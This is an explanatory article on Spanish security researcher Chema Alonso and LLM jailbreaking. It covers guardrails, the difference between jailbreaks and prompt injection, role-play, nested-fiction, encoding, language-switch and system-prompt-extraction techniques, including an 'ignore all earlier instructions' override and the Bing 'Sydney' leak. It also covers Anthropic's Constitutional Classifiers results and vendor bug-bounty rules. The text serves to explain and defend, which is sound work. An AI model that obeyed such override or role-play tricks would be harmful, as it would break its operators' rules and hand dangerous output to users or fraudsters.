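# Chema Alonso on jailbreaking large language models

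## Who Chema Alonso is and what he has published on jailbreaks

Chema Alonso (José María Alonso Cebrián, born in Madrid in 1975) is a Spanish computer-security researcher and technology executive. He writes the blog *Un informático en el lado del mal*, roughly "A computer scientist on the side of evil". The blog lists artificial intelligence among its subjects, and its sidebar advertises a book on jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a large language model (LLM) to break its own safety rules. LLMs, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, are programs trained on large amounts of text that answer by predicting what comes next.

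Alonso has a doctorate in computer security from the Rey Juan Carlos University and ran a consultancy, Informática 64, before he moved into large companies. He is known for tools including FOCA, which gathers an organisation's published documents and reads their metadata for user names, software versions and other details the organisation didn't mean to reveal. In 2017 he and colleagues disclosed DirtyTooth, a Bluetooth problem on iPhones that let a speaker paired to play music switch to another Bluetooth profile and copy the phone's contacts. His RansomCloud demonstration used a rogue app with access to a cloud mailbox to encrypt the victim's email. Neither attack needs a stolen password, because the victim has already given the attacker access for some other purpose. Jailbreaks are similar, since an attacker needs only the text box that the vendor provides.

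Telefónica, the Spanish telecommunications company, put Alonso in charge of its new security unit, ElevenPaths, in June 2013. He joined the company's executive committee in 2016 as chief data officer and held senior digital posts there until 2025. In August 2025 he became a vice president responsible for international development at Cloudflare, an American company whose network sits between websites and their visitors. Cloudflare sells Firewall for AI, which inspects the messages that visitors send to a customer's language model. Because his employer sells this filter, Alonso has a potential conflict of interest in anything he has written about AI filters since joining.

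Alonso presents the blog as a personal one, "sobre sus cosas" ("about his things"), and mixes security and AI with comics and private matters. Much of the material around the posts, such as manuals on attacking web applications, a public chat and a Telegram channel, is for people who work in security or want to. The books' distributors include firms in Colombia and Chile, so he evidently has readers well outside Spain. A wider Spanish public knows him from the television programme *El Hormiguero*, where he has demonstrated hacking.

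### How a chatbot comes to refuse

After its first training, a model has no particular tendency to refuse and continues whatever text it receives, harmful or not. Andrea Miotti, speaking to Tech Monitor as head of AI policy at the research startup Conjecture, called such a base model "fairly amoral and careless". Developers then add guardrails, which are any measures meant to stop forbidden output. Some are part of the model and others are separate programs around it.

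Safety training changes the model itself. In one common method, the company hires contractors to rate the model's answers against a set of guidelines. ChatGPT's version is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The developer typically uses the ratings to train a second model to predict how highly a person would rate an answer, then adjusts the chatbot until its answers get higher predicted ratings. If raters reward refusals of dangerous requests, the chatbot becomes more likely to refuse them. It has no list of banned subjects, and it keeps most of what it learned before. This fits Tech Monitor's description of most LLMs' guardrails as "largely surface-level".

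The system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer places before the conversation, usually hidden from the user. It covers what the chatbot is for, what tone to take and what to avoid. The model receives it as text, followed by the user's text. Filters run outside the model, one on the incoming message and another on the outgoing answer. They can range from a list of words to a smaller model trained to recognise forbidden material.

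Suppose a bank's customer-service chatbot has all of these, and a customer types, "How do I kill a frozen program on my laptop?"

The input filter checks the message first. If it works from a word list, it may block the message for containing "kill", and the model never receives the question. A better filter evaluates the whole sentence and lets it through. The model then processes the question together with the bank's system prompt. If the prompt limits it to banking, it will probably decline and offer help with an account. Otherwise, safety training matters more. A well-trained model can distinguish a question about software from one about hurting somebody, and it explains how to close the program. The output filter then checks that explanation before the customer sees it, and could still block it if, for example, the bank does not want its chatbot giving out commands to type into a computer.

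These refusals can look identical to a customer. The difference matters when somebody publishes a successful bypass, because a screenshot of the forbidden answer rarely shows which guardrail failed, or whether the chatbot had a filter at all. A researcher who can run the model without the bank's additions can tell much more easily.

### Jailbreak and prompt injection

The word "jailbreak" came from phones and games consoles, where it meant removing the manufacturer's restrictions. By the end of 2022, people were also using it for chatbots and trading prompts that worked. The programmer Simon Willison tried jailbreaking ChatGPT that December and got it to suggest cannibalism, using talk of an "opposites world" and some persistence. He considered jailbreaking "subtly different" from prompt injection, which he described as an attack on systems that combine trusted and untrusted text.

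The bank's chatbot shows the difference between jailbreaking and prompt injection. A customer who talks it into giving instructions for a weapon has jailbroken it. The user is the attacker, and the model has broken a safety rule. In a prompt injection, the user can be the victim. Suppose the chatbot also summarises emails that customers forward to it, and a fraudster sends a customer an email with a line telling the chatbot to recommend ringing a certain number. The customer forwards the email, the model follows the fraudster's line instead of the bank's instructions, and the customer rings the fraudster. Safety training would not teach a model to refuse to give out a telephone number like this.

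Some attacks are harder to classify as jailbreaks or prompt injections. A user who tells the model to ignore all earlier instructions and print them out wants to see the system prompt, which may contain nothing dangerous. Prompt injection is the better name for this because the user's text overrides the developer's, though many people would call it a jailbreak.

Alonso worked on a similar fault long before chatbots. In 2010 he presented a paper at the Black Hat security conference on connection-string parameter pollution, which affects web applications that log in to a database with a line of settings. The application builds this line by combining fixed text with the name and password the user types. A semicolon in the typed part can start a new setting, and the database software may accept the attacker's value over the one the programmer chose. Programmers can prevent this by treating the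 typed part strictly as data, so that a semicolon in it can't start a new setting. LLMs have no equally firm boundary. Developers mark which text comes from whom, but the model has to learn to respect the marks, and it can get them wrong. Willison (2026) quotes researchers who call this failure "role confusion" and expect defence against injection to remain "a perpetual whack-a-mole game" until models can really tell the roles apart.

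People use these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest. Universitat de Girona's *Definicions de cap de setmana 8*, a Catalan glossary text, describes prompt injection as the most common type of jailbreak. OWASP, an open community that publishes guidance on secure software, gives prompt injection its own entry, LLM01, in its list of vulnerabilities, which Paradigma Digital's *what prompt hacking is how to avoid it* presents to developers. "Jailbreak" can also cover very ordinary requests. In June 2026, Willison cited Kate Moussouris, who had confirmed that the "jailbreak" that led to an export-control ban on Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 amounted to "fix this code". It is therefore hard to judge a reported jailbreak without knowing what the user typed and how the model responded.

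### The book, the posts and the teaching

The book in Alonso's sidebar is *Hacking IA*, from 0xWord, a Spanish-language publisher of hacking manuals. The book's catalogue entry lists its subjects as jailbreaks, prompt injection, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and unalignment, which in this setting usually means a model departing from the behaviour its developer trained into it. Only jailbreaks and prompt injection are necessarily attacks, since a model can hallucinate, for example, without anyone attacking it.

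*Hacking IA* probably came out no earlier than the second half of 2025. Alonso's sidebar advertises it beside a post from December 2026. An earlier version of the sidebar, beside a post from July 2025, advertises *Hacking & Pentesting con Inteligencia Artificial* and *Quantum Security* but not *Hacking IA*. The publisher's catalogue numbers run in the same order, with *Hacking IA* last. The advertisement names no author, and 0xWord also invites outside writers to publish with it, so the book's appearance in Alonso's sidebar is weak evidence that he wrote it. Its list of subjects shows what he recommends to his readers but doesn't establish that any test or opinion is his.

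The two posts cover topics other than jailbreaks. *LightShed versus NightShade & Glaze* (Alonso, 2025) is about what its headline calls a copyright war over poisoned images. Glaze and Nightshade make small changes to pictures so that AI models trained on them learn the wrong thing, and LightShed is a tool for detecting and undoing those changes. All three came from academic groups, so the post describes other people's research. Poisoning attacks a model by corrupting what it learns, whereas a jailbreak attacks a finished model through its input. Alonso published the post in July 2025, the month before he joined Cloudflare.

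He had made that move by the time of the later post. In *Despídete de RSA y muévete a la Criptografía Post-AI cuanto antes*, Alonso (2026) uses the headline to tell readers to say goodbye to RSA, a long-established encryption method, and switch to "post-AI" cryptography as soon as possible. Neither headline announces a jailbreak, his own or anyone else's.

Alonso is also listed as a director of Deusto's *Inteligencia Artificial para Expertos en Ciberseguridad*, a university programme for working security specialists. Students learn to make and detect deepfakes, to use language models in penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses) and to protect machine-learning systems against adversarial attacks. Jailbreaks are adversarial attacks, since they target the model itself. In his endorsement of the programme, Alonso warns about quantum computers, while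 his fellow director, Pablo García Bringas, writes that generative AI has opened a new front in cybersecurity "para el que no estamos preparados" ("for which we are not prepared").

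## The kinds of bypass he describes and why they work

The advertisement for *Hacking IA* on Alonso's blog doesn't mention any particular technique, product or test, and other people provide the cases that best explain the common kinds of bypass. These include giving the model a role to play, disguising the text of a request, switching to another language, and getting the model to repeat its system prompt.

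Many lists of jailbreaks sort them by how the attacker writes the prompt. A team at the University of Granada sorts them by the weakness in the model that lets the prompt work. Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues (2026), in *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, use four categories:

- **Competing objectives:** the model's training to be helpful outweighs its training to refuse.
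- **Mismatched generalisation:** the model understands a form of input that its safety training did not cover.
- **Adversarial robustness:** a change to the input, often one that means nothing to a person, flips the model's response.
- **Mixed attacks:** the prompt exploits more than one of these weaknesses.

*An In-depth Analysis of Jailbreaking Through Domain Characterization of LLM Training Sets*, by Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and Herrera-Triguero, also analyzes jailbreaks by "domain", or kind of language. A model is first trained on fiction, program code, puzzles, forum arguments and dozens of human languages, but its safety training covers a much smaller range. Analyzing jailbreaks this way is useful to developers because two prompts that look alike can expose failures that need different fixes. More safety examples in Basque might fix a failure in Basque, but they wouldn't do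 much for a model that stops following its rules whenever someone asks for a story.

### Role-play and personas

In a role-play jailbreak, the user asks the model to answer as a character or sets the request inside a story, and the model gives an answer it would refuse to give if asked directly. Willison's "opposites world" of December 2022 was an early example.

Vendors want their chatbots to write fiction. The people who rate answers during training presumably prefer a villain who sounds like one, so the model learns to stay in character. It also learns to refuse dangerous requests. These lessons rarely conflict, since a poisoner in a detective novel can be frightening without a usable recipe. They conflict when the user insists that the story needs the recipe. In this failure of competing objectives, the model has no fixed rule that puts safety first, so its answer depends on which training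 has the stronger effect on that particular text.

CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of software vulnerabilities, has published a notice of two jailbreaks it calls systemic. In one, which the person who reported it named "Inception", the user asks the model to imagine a fictional scenario and then a second scenario inside it, where the guardrails may fail. The same syntax worked across the eight services the notice lists as affected: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral AI.

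That points to something the companies' training methods have in common. If one company had made a mistake in its filter, the same text would be unlikely to work on its competitors' products. But the eight services aren't fully independent, because Microsoft built Copilot largely on OpenAI's models. A service can also appear on such a list whether the method works on it nearly every time or only occasionally.

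The other jailbreak in the notice involves asking the model how it should *not* reply. To refuse reliably, a model has to recognise forbidden answers, which means it has learned a good deal about what they contain. The user exploits this by requesting the forbidden answer as an example of bad behaviour, and still gets the answer.

Developers would do better to train a chatbot to judge whether text would do harm if somebody copied it out of the story. Refusing dark fiction altogether would make the chatbot useless to novelists and lose the vendor customers. A character's threats mostly wouldn't do harm outside the story, but accurate quantities and temperatures would. The model therefore has to assess the content and give the fictional setting little weight, which is harder to train than refusing certain subjects.

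Role-play can involve mismatched generalisation as well as competing objectives, because a story inside a story is an unusual form of input and safety training may have included too few of them. A developer could test this by adding nested stories to the safety training. If the model then refused the dangerous ones and still wrote the rest, lack of coverage was probably the main cause. If refusals increased only as the model got worse at fiction generally, the two objectives were in conflict.

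### Encoded and disguised text

A user can also disguise a request, for example with a simple code or an odd spelling, so that a filter misses it but the model can still interpret it. If the bank's input filter works from a word list, a disguised message gets through because it doesn't contain the listed word. A filter that uses a small language model could still miss text that only the larger chatbot can decode.

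The chatbot itself can then fail for a different reason. Its first training included a lot of program code, puzzles and garbled text, which it learned to make sense of because this helped it predict what came next. Its safety training consisted mostly of ordinary sentences. The model can therefore understand a disguised request that lacks the features that usually lead to a refusal. This is a fairly pure case of mismatched generalisation. The filter's failure falls outside the Granada taxonomy, which concerns the model's training.

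Greater ability can make a model more vulnerable to encoded requests. A weak model that can't decode a request can't act on it either. When its successor learns to decode the request, the developer has to make sure that the refusals improve too. Models that reason in writing before they answer may have some advantage, since they often write out the decoded request, and safety training is more likely to have covered the plain version.

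Rewriting a harmful request as verse, without encoding it, can also weaken a model's refusals, even though anyone reading the poem would understand the request. This suggests that the refusals depend partly on the style of the request and not only on its harmful purpose.

Vendors can decode known encodings before they check a message, and they can check the answer as well. This deals with the disguises they have thought of. Blocking all encoded text would be a poor solution for a general chatbot, because programmers have good reasons to paste it in.

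### Changes of language

A model may refuse a request in English but answer it in a language with far fewer speakers online. The cause is much the same as with encoding. Initial training gives the model some command of many languages, but the developer writes safety examples and hires raters in fewer of them. Refusals carry over to other languages to some extent because models represent the same meaning in partly similar ways across languages, but they carry over less well to languages in which the model has seen little text.

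Spanish is an unlikely weak point, because it is one of the best-represented languages on the internet and a large market for every major vendor. Alonso's readers are likely to see screenshots of chatbots giving forbidden answers in Spanish, but these don't establish that Spanish caused the failure, since the same request might have worked in English. A tester needs to send equivalent requests in both languages, several times each, because a model can give different answers to identical text. A bypass in a rare language may also produce wrong or incomplete instructions if the model barely writes that language, in which case counting refusals alone would exaggerate the danger.

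Portuguese, a less obvious gap, has more than 250 million speakers but is largely missing from tests of requests written as verse. Results from English poems may not hold for it because its metre and word forms are different. A harmful request in Portuguese verse would combine an unusual style with a change of language, both of which are cases of mismatched generalisation. If the poem also asked the model to speak as a character, it would be a mixed attack in the Granada sense.

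When an attack combines several techniques, one success gives little indication of which ones caused it. A tester can remove the character, the verse and the change of language one at a time and see when the refusals return. Vendors need this information because they may otherwise build defenses against a part of the prompt that had no effect.

The Granada team's remaining category, adversarial robustness, doesn't match any of these techniques very well. The standard example is a string of apparently meaningless characters that a person would be unlikely to think of typing. A computer finds it by trying many variations and keeping those that make a refusal less likely.

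### Extracting the system prompt

In February 2023, days after Microsoft introduced Bing Chat, Kevin Liu got it to print the hidden text that came before the conversation. Willison (2023) reproduced part of it. The instructions required the chatbot to identify itself as Bing Search and never disclose its internal alias, Sydney. They barred it from writing jokes or poems "for influential politicians, activists or state heads". If a user asked for the rules, it had to decline because they were "confidential and permanent".

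Nothing in those lines is dangerous to know. The Granada team defines a jailbreak as involving unsafe output, so this leak fits the taxonomy badly. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI harms and failures, describes the leak as prompt injection and files it under privacy and security.

The leak was possible because a chatbot receives its instructions and the user's message as one sequence of text. Most software has a trust boundary, which separates material the program can rely on from material anyone might have written. In a language model, the system prompt and the user's message are on the same side of that boundary. The system prompt has to be in the model's input for the model to follow it, and the model is good at repeating earlier text because users often want a passage quoted or summarised. A rule against disclosure is one more sentence in the sequence, and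 a user's message can override it.

Marking whose text is whose helps less than a developer might hope. The researchers Willison quotes on "role confusion" found that a change almost invisible to a person could completely alter the role the model assigned to a piece of text. They also describe the boundaries between roles as continuous. An attacker might therefore gradually shift the model's interpretation with text that looks innocent. The model's sensitivity to almost invisible changes is a failure of adversarial robustness, so that category may be more relevant to prompt injection than to the other three techniques.

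Microsoft seems to have blocked Liu's wording quickly. His original prompt no longer worked by that Friday, and he guessed that the company had done little more than adjust a content filter. He then got the instructions again with another method, so the underlying fault remained. A vendor can add an output filter that blocks exact copies of the system prompt, but it would miss a good paraphrase.

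Developers should therefore write a system prompt on the assumption that customers will read it. It shouldn't contain a password, since anyone who extracts the text can use it. Business rules can cause trouble too. Suppose the bank's prompt allows the chatbot to refund fees of up to €50. A customer who finds this out will ask for €50, and a persuasive one may get the chatbot to offer €500. If the bank sets the limit in its payment software, customers may still learn what it is, but the larger refund will fail whatever the chatbot has offered. Likewise, the bank's server should give the model only the records that this customer is entitled to see.

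A system prompt that appears to have been extracted can also be partly or entirely invented. A model asked for its instructions produces a likely continuation, which need not be a copy of the real system prompt. Many supposed system prompts have circulated online, so a model may have learned what they usually look like and can make up a convincing one.

Repeating the request in new conversations is a reasonable first check, because invented text will often change between attempts. A better check is to find a rule in the text that would produce some odd behaviour and see whether the chatbot behaves that way. Agreement between people who used different methods also helps, provided they hadn't read each other's results. The evidence for Bing Chat was stronger because Microsoft later confirmed that the rules were genuine.

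The same questions apply to a more recent report, *Filtran instrucciones secretas de la IA de WhatsApp* ("Secret instructions from WhatsApp's AI leaked"), which the Spanish-language blog elhacker.NET published in October 2026. The verb *filtran* ("they leak") has no named subject, so it is unclear from the headline whether a user extracted the instructions from the chatbot or somebody with access passed them on. Only an extraction would be evidence of a weakness in the model, and the extracted text would need the checks above before anyone treated it as Meta's own.

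## What he concludes about safety filters and vendors

The best evidence of Alonso's view of guardrails is the description of his forty-minute talk on 19 February 2026. That description, Cloudflare's *AI Weaknesses, Risks and Security Protections* (2026), lists jailbreaking and prompt injection alongside hallucinations, bias and inaccurate data, and says that together these weaknesses "necessitate the deployment of guardrails at every interaction point". Alonso or a colleague may have written that sentence, so it shows the position he was presenting, though perhaps not in his own words.

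An interaction point is presumably any place where text enters or leaves the model. The bank's chatbot has several, since it receives the customer's message, reads a forwarded email, sends a request to the payment software and writes a reply. A filter on the customer's message would miss an instruction hidden in the email. According to the description, AI agents, models that carry out tasks for somebody, are now clients of online services as well as adversaries. The bank can't block every automated visitor, because some will be working for its customers.

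This advice suggests that Alonso doesn't expect developers to remove the weakness from the models any time soon. It doesn't show that he thinks they never will, since a careful company might want several guardrails even if each one worked well. The description includes no failure rate or vendor responses to reports of jailbreaks. There is also no earlier statement from him on guardrails that would show a change of view.

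Alonso's background may explain his emphasis on containment. In Cloudflare TV's *From SQL Injection to Cloudflare VP*, he traces his start in hacking to a 1998 paper on SQL injection, an attack where someone types text that a database then runs as a command. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the text separately, but they can't reliably do that with an LLM.

The advice also suits his employer. Cloudflare's *Block unsafe prompts targeting your LLM endpoints with Firewall for AI* promotes a filter that customers can switch on without changing their application. But a filter between visitors and a website wouldn't check a document that the chatbot fetched from the company's own files, so a developer who took "every interaction point" literally would need more than this product.

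### What one success shows

A screenshot of a jailbreak can show that a bypass exists, but it gives very little information about how often it works. If a tester sends a prompt once and gets a forbidden answer, the 95% confidence interval for the attack success rate (the share of attempts that produce forbidden output) runs from 2.5% to 100%. The lower end is 2.5% because the usual method excludes only rates that would make a success on the first try less than 2.5% likely.

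More attempts narrow the interval. Ten successes in ten attempts raise the lower end to 69%, while three in ten give an interval of about 7% to 65%. People also tend to publish the attempts that worked. If a screenshot shows the only success in twenty attempts, the interval is roughly 0.1% to 25%, but readers can't calculate that unless they know about the nineteen failures.

A low success rate can still be a serious problem because an attacker can keep trying. Suppose a filter stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent. The chance that it stops all of 100 attempts is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of at least one success.

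Real attempts aren't independent. A filter that blocks a message once will probably block an exact copy. In the extreme case, 1% of prompts always work and the rest never do, so an attacker who sends one randomly chosen prompt 100 times still has only a 1% chance of success. An attacker who reads each refusal and changes the wording can do much better than the 63% chance that 100 independent attempts would give. The vendor may also notice the failed attempts and close the account. Once somebody publishes a working prompt, other people can succeed on their first try.

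For a test to be useful, therefore, testers need to report how many attacks they tried and how they chose them. They should also measure how often the filter blocks harmless requests, since a filter that blocked everything would have an attack success rate of zero.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published detailed measurements of this kind for the filters around its Claude models. *Constitutional Classifiers* describes separate models that check Claude's inputs and outputs. The developers first write a "constitution", a set of rules on which content to allow and which to forbid. It might allow a recipe for mustard and forbid one for mustard gas. A language model then uses the rules to write many example requests and answers, including versions in other languages and in the style of known jailbreaks. Training the classifiers on these examples directly addresses mismatched generalisation.

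In an automated test with 10,000 artificially generated jailbreak prompts, the attack success rate was 86% against Claude with only its safety training and 4.4% with the classifiers added. The prompts used advanced techniques, so 86% is not an estimate of how often an ordinary user's attempt would succeed. But both versions faced the same kind of attack, so the comparison gives good support to Alonso's advice to add guardrails outside the model.

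NeuronFeed's *Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers block 95% of AI jailbreak attempts* reports that 183 outside researchers spent over 3,000 hours across two months testing an earlier prototype, with rewards of up to $15,000. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that works across many requests. To count, a method had to get answers to all ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms, and nobody found one that did. Someone who got a few dangerous answers, each with a different trick, would not have met this standard.

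Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that one participant in a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting faults, later found a universal jailbreak for the system.

The filters also added 23.7% to the computing needed to run Claude and raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. NeuronFeed calls that increase statistically insignificant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, where it would amount to about 19 extra refusals. It could matter much more for a popular chatbot, which would refuse an extra 3,800 of every million harmless requests.

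*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports on the successor. Its developers first attacked the old system and found two kinds of attack that it handled badly. In one, the user scatters a harmful request through harmless text, such as pieces of a computer program, and asks the model to reassemble it. In the other, the user gets the model to disguise its answer, for example by using innocent names for chemicals, so that a classifier that sees only the answer may not flag it.

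The developers responded with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request. This made the system more robust but increased the computation it needed by 50%. They then added a first classifier that needs less computation and sends only suspicious conversations to the exchange classifier. The production version reduces the computation for this first check further by using internal signals that Claude has already computed while processing the conversation.

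| System | Added computing, with the old system as 100 | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Old system | 100 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 27.8 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Production version | 3.5 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is the reduction in compute. If the old system added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model, the production version would add less than 1%. Wrongful refusals fell by a smaller proportion, from 0.073% of traffic to 0.050% in the newer comparison. Using the earlier figure of 0.38% for the old system would overstate that reduction, putting it at almost nine-tenths.

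Testers spent 1,700 hours attacking the production version without finding a universal jailbreak. The rate in the table corresponds to one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. Because it is based on a single event, the rate is very uncertain despite the many attempts. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028 vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts, which includes the old system's rate. The new system may well be more robust, but this count alone doesn't establish that.

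These are also a company's tests of its own product, and they cover only a narrow group of dangerous subjects. Weapons recipes are easier to define than fraud, where a harmful email can look exactly like a legitimate one. *Constitutional Classifiers++* acknowledges that no defence is perfectly robust and that attackers typically find new ways around defences that used to work.

### What vendors will pay to hear about

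Google's bug-bounty rules of October 2023 excluded jailbreaks in a user's own session. Someone who persuaded Google's chatbot to write something forbidden couldn't claim a reward if nobody else saw it. The rules accepted extraction of a system prompt only if the prompt exposed sensitive information. Under a rule like this, extracting a prompt that contained a password would qualify for a reward, but extracting one that only told the chatbot to be polite would not.

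There is a reasonable case for this. Bug bounties developed to reward reports of faults that let an attacker cross a security boundary, for example by reading another customer's messages. A person who jailbreaks a chatbot in their own session hasn't reached anyone else's data. The vendor also can't fix most jailbreaks with a single code change, and if it paid for each new wording, it could receive an almost endless supply. Google still accepted the reports through a separate channel for problems with content.

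Van hamme, in *Jailbreaking*, describes the companies' attitude more bluntly: "Companies do not care about jailbreaking, and we cannot (entirely) disagree!" Saying that companies do not care is too strong for one that paid people to attack its classifiers, but it describes fairly well how vendors have treated ordinary screenshots of a chatbot being rude or explaining how to pick a lock.

The main objection is that a jailbreak may cause harm outside the session. If a chatbot gives a user working instructions for a weapon, the possible victims never used the chatbot. The idea of a user's "own session" is even less useful for an agent, which can send emails or run programs that affect other people. Rewards also influence what researchers look for, and a researcher who can't get paid for a jailbreak has less reason to test it properly and more reason to post it for attention.

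Vendors have since made room for some of these cases:

- **Google** opened a separate reward programme for AI faults in October 2025. It covers attacks that make an AI product take harmful actions or leak a victim's data, and still leaves jailbreaks to the channel for content problems.
- **OpenAI** keeps general jailbreaks out of its public bounties but runs separate contests on particular dangers. In August 2025 it offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5 past its biological and chemical safety questions. A safety bounty that it opened in March 2026 covers prompt injections that hijack a victim's agent, provided they work at least half the time.
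- **Microsoft** excludes prompt injections that have no security impact on anyone except the attacker.
- **Anthropic** pays for universal jailbreaks of its classifiers. In May 2025 it raised the top reward to $25,000.

OpenAI requires an injection to work half the time, so a researcher has to repeat the attack and can't claim the money with a single screenshot. The rule would also exclude an injection that worked once in twenty attempts, even though a criminal could send it to thousands of people.

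All four companies will pay for an attack that harms another user, and OpenAI and Anthropic will also pay for a method that reliably gets a model to give very dangerous information. They usually pay nothing for an isolated forbidden answer.

### The export control on Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government reacted far more strongly to a reported jailbreak than one would expect from these reward rules. Late on Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after Anthropic announced their launch.

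Paubox's *Commerce Department lifts export controls on two Anthropic AI models* explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same technology, but Fable 5 has extra restrictions on biology and cybersecurity. A jailbreak that removed all of those restrictions would give an ordinary customer something close to Mythos 5. The reported jailbreak seems to have been much more limited. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic believed the government was worried about a way around the safeguards on certain cybersecurity tasks, including finding software vulnerabilities.

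The Stack quotes Anthropic as saying the order required it to suspend access for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including its own foreign employees. Anthropic then disabled both models for all customers, including Americans. Its other models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

HEAL Security reports that the letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, relied on a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies important to national security. The letter also cited a rule that lets the department require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use. The government could act under either provision on what it feared somebody might do with the models, without first defining a jailbreak or showing how often the bypass worked. Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known US use of export controls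 of this kind.

Anthropic called the order the result of a "misunderstanding". It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". Anthropic had an interest in making the problem sound small, but Moussouris's "fix this code" account makes its description more believable. Without a published test from the government, outsiders can't estimate the attack success rate or tell how much dangerous help the model gave.

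Even an accurate success rate wouldn't show whether "fix this code" was a dangerous request. To repair a vulnerability, a model usually has to find it first, and an attacker can use the same finding to break in. Safeguards that blocked all such requests would also stop programmers from making their software safer. Willison linked to Moussouris under a headline about harm to American cyber defence. By 15 June, over 60 American security experts and executives had signed an open letter asking the government to lift the control.

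The Commerce Department later did so under an agreement with Anthropic. The company restored access and, Paubox reports, deployed the models with new guardrails and classifiers meant to block jailbreaks. This resembles the remedy in the description of Alonso's February talk. The models' usefulness to programmers who want their code fixed depends largely on how often the new classifiers wrongly flag their requests as attacks.
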